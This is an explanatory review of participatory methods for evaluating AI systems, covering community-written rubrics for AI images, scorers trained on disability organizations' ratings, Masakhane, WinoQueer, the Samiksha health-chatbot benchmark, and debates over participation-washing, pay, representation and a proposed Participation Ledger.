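1. In hour-long online workshops, participants considered 10 or 16 images of each object, some generated by AI and some real photographs. Blind participants heard descriptions. The participants said whether each image could represent the object to the general public, and why.
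2. They listed the features that mattered most and gave their reasons.
3. The researchers dropped features that participants strongly disagreed about or considered less essential. They turned the remaining 5 to 10 per object into yes/no criteria.
4. An image counts as appropriate only if it meets every criterion.

A picture of a guide cane, for example, must show a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, not a wooden walking stick. Participants explained that most people who use walking sticks are sighted, so a picture that confuses the two leaves out something specific to blind people's lives.

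Some criteria express preferences that an accurate description of the object would not reveal. For example, braille notetakers commonly have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, but the blind participants consistently preferred to see the braille keyboard, partly because it fits their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write rubrics for the same objects, its criteria for the notetaker included a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its mridangam rubric left out the black circle on the drumhead, which the drum needs for its tone. But its saree rubric was close to the participants' version, so the workshops added most for the objects that GPT-4o described poorly.

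The researchers then generated 50 images of each object with five image models. For each object, the team member who had run the workshops applied the rubric by hand, and GPT-4o applied it automatically. The last column of this table, calculated from the first, shows how often a judge would agree with the human if it simply failed every image:

| Object | Images the human passed (%) | GPT-4o's agreement with the human (%) | Agreement from failing every image (%) |
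|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40 | 84 | 60 |
| Pallanguzhi | 18 | 78 | 82 |
| Kasavu saree | 12 | 88 | 88 |
| Mridangam | 10 | 84 | 90 |
| Braille notetaker | 8 | 82 | 92 |
| Chundan Vallam | 0 | 83 | 100 |

GPT-4o agreed with the human check 78% to 88% of the time, but failing every image would have done at least as well for every object except the guide cane. GPT-4o was also too lenient about five of the six objects. The reported rates imply that about three quarters of the notetaker images it passed had failed the human check.

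GPT-4o judged some features much better than others. It agreed with the human 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille cells were valid and 43% on the shape of the boat's stern. Because one missed criterion is enough to fail an image, GPT-4o could reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

These figures compare GPT-4o with a researcher, not with the participants. When the researchers applied the rubrics to the workshop images, their judgments matched the participants' majority view over 80% of the time. But the participants' comments on those images had shaped the rubrics, so a test on new images would be more convincing.

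### Scorers trained on a community's ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) presents a method that replaces the checklist with a trained model. Three disability organizations took part: one in Kenya for people with vision impairments, another in Kenya for people of short stature, and one in the United States for people with dwarfism.

Each organization had put together a library of 400 captioned photographs showing its members as they wanted to be seen. The Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments began with a workshop of 16 people and consulted more than 50 in total. It wanted pictures of blind students in education and careers, to counter the belief that educating them is pointless because they won't find jobs.

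The researchers aimed to give each organization 300 AI-generated images to rate, made by running 100 of its captions through three image generators. One lead from each organization rated the images from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The researchers then trained a separate copy of Phi-4-Multimodal, a small Microsoft model that processes text and images, to predict each lead's ratings.

The leads gave each image one overall rating because they found it hard to judge representation separately from image quality, and because the researchers didn't want to impose their own categories. An overall rating can differ from a rubric's result. For example, the lead for people with vision impairments would give a high rating to a respectful classroom scene in which a student has both hands on a braille machine, even if the machine looked slightly wrong. The same image would fail a rubric that required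 an accurate machine.

To test the scorers, the researchers had the same leads rate 90 to 120 new images per community. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which checks whether the scorer and the lead put each pair of images in the same order. If there are no ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of pairs in the same order and *D* the number in opposite order. A value of 0.5 therefore means that they agree on three pairs out of four, and 0 means no better than chance. These were the results:

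| Method | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its caption | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore, in which a language model rates that match | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without the community's ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Training on a community's ratings clearly improved Phi-4, but there is weaker evidence that it beats existing measures. The scorers did better than LLaVAScore in all three communities, though no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

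People's ratings are also inconsistent, which limits how well any scorer can do. The lead for people with vision impairments rated some of the images again six months later. The two sets of ratings agreed at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.24 between the scorer and the lead. Some ratings fell because the lead noticed errors they had missed the first time, such as an out-of-place blindfold.

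Every scorer was trained and tested on one person's ratings. The researchers justify this by saying that the lead had the authority to speak for the organization after months of consultation. Comparing the scorers' output with other members' ratings would still help show how much the scorers learned about the community and how much about one person's taste.

### Translation, stereotypes and health questions

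Masakhane, a grassroots community that develops language technology for African languages, gives its members much more control. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues report in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) that it grew to over 400 participants from at least 20 countries within a year. Anyone could join without qualifications, and members voted on meeting agendas. They learned to train translation models with free online tools, so someone who joined hoping to translate school materials could end up building the model.

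The group created benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and speakers evaluated the translations for about a third of them. Standard benchmarks had left out most of these languages. Researchers who couldn't read a language had relied on automatic scores that might not suit it. One of the main collections of translated text had been written for missionary work.

Outside assessments of Masakhane are positive but can't isolate its effect. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that research on Swahili and Hausa grew steeply after 2018, around the time Masakhane began. Other causes could explain that growth. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) calls the project's success unparalleled, but recommends that researchers and communities discuss their goals first, because people may not know which technologies could help them.

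*WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of bias against LGBTQ+ people, built from stereotypes that community members reported. The researchers asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person or group, and the other applies it to a straight or cisgender one. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the LGBTQ+ version a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference.

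Some earlier tests treated being queer as a single characteristic, and others applied the same stereotypes to every group within the community. The WinoQueer benchmark can test separately for stereotypes about particular groups, such as the claim that transgender people are faking their identity. The models tested, which date from 2022 or earlier, generally assigned the stereotyped sentences a higher probability than the alternatives, but this may not predict how a current chatbot treats a gay user.

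Samiksha, an evaluation of health chatbots in India, draws on both organizations' advice and individuals' experience. To build it, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, 2025) first interviewed five civil-society organizations about what people ask and what makes a good answer. Fifteen paid data workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Twenty-three workers, including 12 of the question writers, rated three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

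The questions often involve other people's advice. One person asks whether papaya leaves help against dengue, and another asks whether women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. A third wants to know what to do when older women in the family say to breastfeed immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevent it. Medical exam questions give the patient's symptoms but rarely what the family thinks.

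Two AI judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, gave almost every answer close to the top score. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's scores, compared with 0.40 between the two judges. Because the judges' scores varied so little, the low correlation doesn't mean they were wrong about nearly every answer. But the choice of judge affected which model won. In direct comparisons, Qwen3 came first with the data workers and Sarvam-M came first with GPT-4o, while Llama 3.1 came last with all the judges. The data workers' preference doesn't prove that Qwen3 gives safer advice, because they said they found accuracy hard to assess.

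### Whether participation changes the systems

These studies show that affected people notice things that other tests miss. There is much less evidence that their contributions change the systems people use.

In research settings, community data can change a model's behavior. Felkner and colleagues trained most of their models further on either news articles or tweets about LGBTQ+ issues. Both reduced the measured bias, but the tweets, which included community members' own writing, reduced it more. However, the people who wrote the tweets didn't help decide to use them for training, so they participated only by supplying data.

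The community scorers could also serve as filters. In a simulation, the researchers kept only images with a predicted rating of at least 4. Phi-4 without the community's ratings kept 95% to 100% of the images that the leads considered bad. The community scorers kept 20% to 50% of the bad images and 69% to 90% of the good ones.

Participants can also build parts of a system themselves. Feng, Wang and colleagues contacted 236 researchers for *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), obtained 61 language models and combined up to 32 of them. The best combinations outperformed the strongest conventional models in the comparison by up to 15.42%. This is evidence that decentralized development can work, but because the participants were academics who train language models, it doesn't show that the approach serves people whom AI has neglected.

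*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) reviews the documents of four participatory projects on AI and urban planning. In one, residents' prompts and preferences were used in training an image model, and workshop feedback led to changes in the annotation tool. Three of the projects only partly documented which contributions had led to which changes, and the fourth didn't document this at all. Participants may have had influence that went unrecorded, but an outsider can't check this.

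The papers on the rubrics, the scorers and Samiksha don't report that any company changed or delayed a product because of the results. Johnson and colleagues warn that participants may see no immediate benefit. *Gender Shades* did lead companies to improve their products, but two researchers designed that audit themselves. Publicity may therefore do more to change products than participation alone, though a community could use both.

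### Participation-washing and unpaid work

Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" to warn against projects that claim to be participatory but exploit people or leave the balance of power unchanged. They distinguish short-term consultation from what they call participation as justice, which requires long-term partnerships that benefit everyone involved. Consultation can become a performance in which experts listen to people and then ignore them.

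By this standard, the rubric workshops were consultation, as Johnson and colleagues say themselves, because participants attended one-time workshops and the researchers wrote the final rubrics. The workshops still produced useful information, such as the blind participants' preference for braille keyboards. But a company that published such a rubric would mislead people if it claimed that blind people had approved its image generator.

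Samiksha shows how a test's format can override participants' advice. The civil-society organizations said a good answer should begin by asking for missing details, because people often leave them out. But the test allowed only one reply to each question, and the researchers reduced the advice to four general criteria that don't specifically reward asking. The UK medical trial showed how much can go wrong when a chatbot lacks necessary information.

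The five organizations were also unpaid. They were willing to help but could spare only a few hours, which is partly why the researchers only interviewed them. Hamna and colleagues plan to pay organizations in future projects. When participation is unpaid, well-funded groups can take part more easily than the small organizations closest to the people affected.

Pay can also be unequal. In the rubric study, participants in the UK received £75, and those in India received 500 rupees, less than £10. Living costs explain some of the difference, but people with similar expertise still received very different amounts.

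The disability organizations that contributed to the scorers had contracts that included financial support, and they decide who can access their photo libraries. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) mention another option, a Mozilla Data Collective feature that lets communities charge for their data. They also warn that a system can serve people poorly even when its dataset represents them. Payment recognizes people's work but doesn't give them a say in how developers use it.

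### Who speaks for a community

Eight people can't represent everyone in Kerala. Johnson and colleagues treat participants as experts in their own experience and warn against generalizing to the whole community. A small group can still identify an obvious mistake, such as a mridangam without its black circle, but its judgments are much weaker evidence about matters of taste.

Samiksha's question writers were native speakers aged 19 to 36 who used chatbots regularly, and 14 of the 15 had studied at university. Their concerns may differ from those of older people in villages who have never used a chatbot. The organizations know more about such people, but secondhand, and their representatives stressed that their observations were no substitute for users' input.

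Choosing an organization to speak for its members has similar problems. The organization can consult widely and negotiate with developers, but it may overlook members who disagree with its leaders. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) examines the brokers who connect communities with developers, including how they handle differences in power. Brokers make participation easier to organize, but they influence whom the developers hear.

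The workshop participants disagreed among themselves about a third of the images. Some accepted a guide cane with red reflective tape and others didn't, so the researchers left the tape out of the rubric. This avoids taking sides, but it also removes any record that the question mattered to people. If most participants share one background, the criteria they agree on may simply reflect that background.

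Samiksha's organizations also gave conflicting advice. One favored reassuring, perhaps slightly optimistic answers that direct people to a clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. Averaging these views could produce a standard that neither organization supports.

Evaluators could instead report the results under each version of a contested criterion. An image with red tape would then pass for some participants and fail for others. Jury learning similarly shows how a verdict depends on who is on the jury. Johnson and colleagues also suggest further discussion to see whether people can agree. When a product has to show one picture, the developer still has to choose, but both methods make it clear whose preference the developer chose.

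### Cost and comparison

Participation takes time, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't cover the thousands of communities that a general-purpose model affects. Meaningful participation has to start again in each new setting, and Sloane and colleagues see a basic conflict between this and the software business, which expects to enter new markets without a proportional rise in costs.

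A developer could avoid some of this effort by asking community members to check an AI-written rubric first, and holding workshops only where it is badly wrong. This would have saved effort on the Kasavu saree and revealed the problem with the braille notetaker. But people may correct the draft's mistakes without considering what it leaves out. In Samiksha, workers wrote several questions about rat bites after the researchers gave an example about snakebite, a small sign that what people are shown first can influence what they write.

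The scorers need several hundred ratings per community, and their accuracy improved as the number grew. The organizations also committed to three or four months of research activities. The single lead's claim to speak for others depends on earlier consultation, so a company that just paid one person for an afternoon of ratings would get a cheaper scorer, but that person would not have the same basis for speaking for others.

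Locally designed tests also produce scores that can't be compared across groups. A rating of 4 from a Kenyan organization may not mean the same as a 4 from an American one. Pass rates on rubrics depend on the number of criteria. An image model that meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes a rubric with five criteria 59% of the time and one with ten 35% of the time. The pass rates of 40% for guide canes and 0% for racing boats therefore don't prove that image models work better for blind people in Britain than for people in Kerala.

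Comparisons within a community avoid this problem. The Kerala rubrics can show which of several image models draws the boat best, or whether a new version is better than the last. That is enough for someone choosing a model for use in Kerala. A developer who wants one model for everyone still has to decide how much weight to give each community, which participation doesn't settle.

### Local control and repeatable tests

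Developers of general-purpose models can't consult everyone whom the model might affect. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the age of foundation models* that communities can still shape how such a model works in a particular setting, which they call the "surface layer". People in Kerala could set the standard for pictures of their own festivals without helping to design the whole model. Both the rubrics and the scorers follow this approach.

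This makes participation more manageable, but a local standard can't give the underlying model abilities it lacks. None of the 50 racing-boat images met the Kerala rubric, so a filter based on it would have left the user with no picture. Someone would have to retrain the image model or choose another, and the community may have no influence over that decision.

Mushkani proposes a Participation Ledger to connect people's concerns to later changes. It is a structured record that an organization keeps alongside its software. If residents complain that AI-generated street designs leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths, the process works like this:

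1. The organization records the complaint, together with the residents' terms for consent and payment.
2. Its software team records what it changed in response.
3. The team turns the complaint into a test, for example a fixed set of prompts and a rubric for accessible paths.
4. It runs the test on each new version and records the results.
5. If a new version fails, an authorized community representative can issue a "capability voucher", a formal request to pause that function until the team fixes the problem.
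6. Residents can earn credits when their test catches a failure, and the organization can exchange these for payment.

A workshop comment would become a lasting check, like the tests programmers keep for bugs they have already fixed. The ledger would also partly address the criticism of participation-washing, because outsiders could see whether a contribution had led to anything. Payment could continue as long as a test remained useful.

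So far, Mushkani has shown only that sample entries fit the proposed format, and hasn't tested the ledger in a working public service. The vouchers are binding only where an organization has agreed to honor them, for example in a city's contract with a software company. The ledger records the software team's own account of what it changed and why, so reviewers still need to check that account.

Detailed records could also expose participants who criticized a public agency, or discourage people who don't want their views on file from taking part. Mushkani recommends pseudonyms and limited access, but these make it harder for outsiders to verify who took part. And an organization could fill in every field of these records and still ignore the residents' main request.
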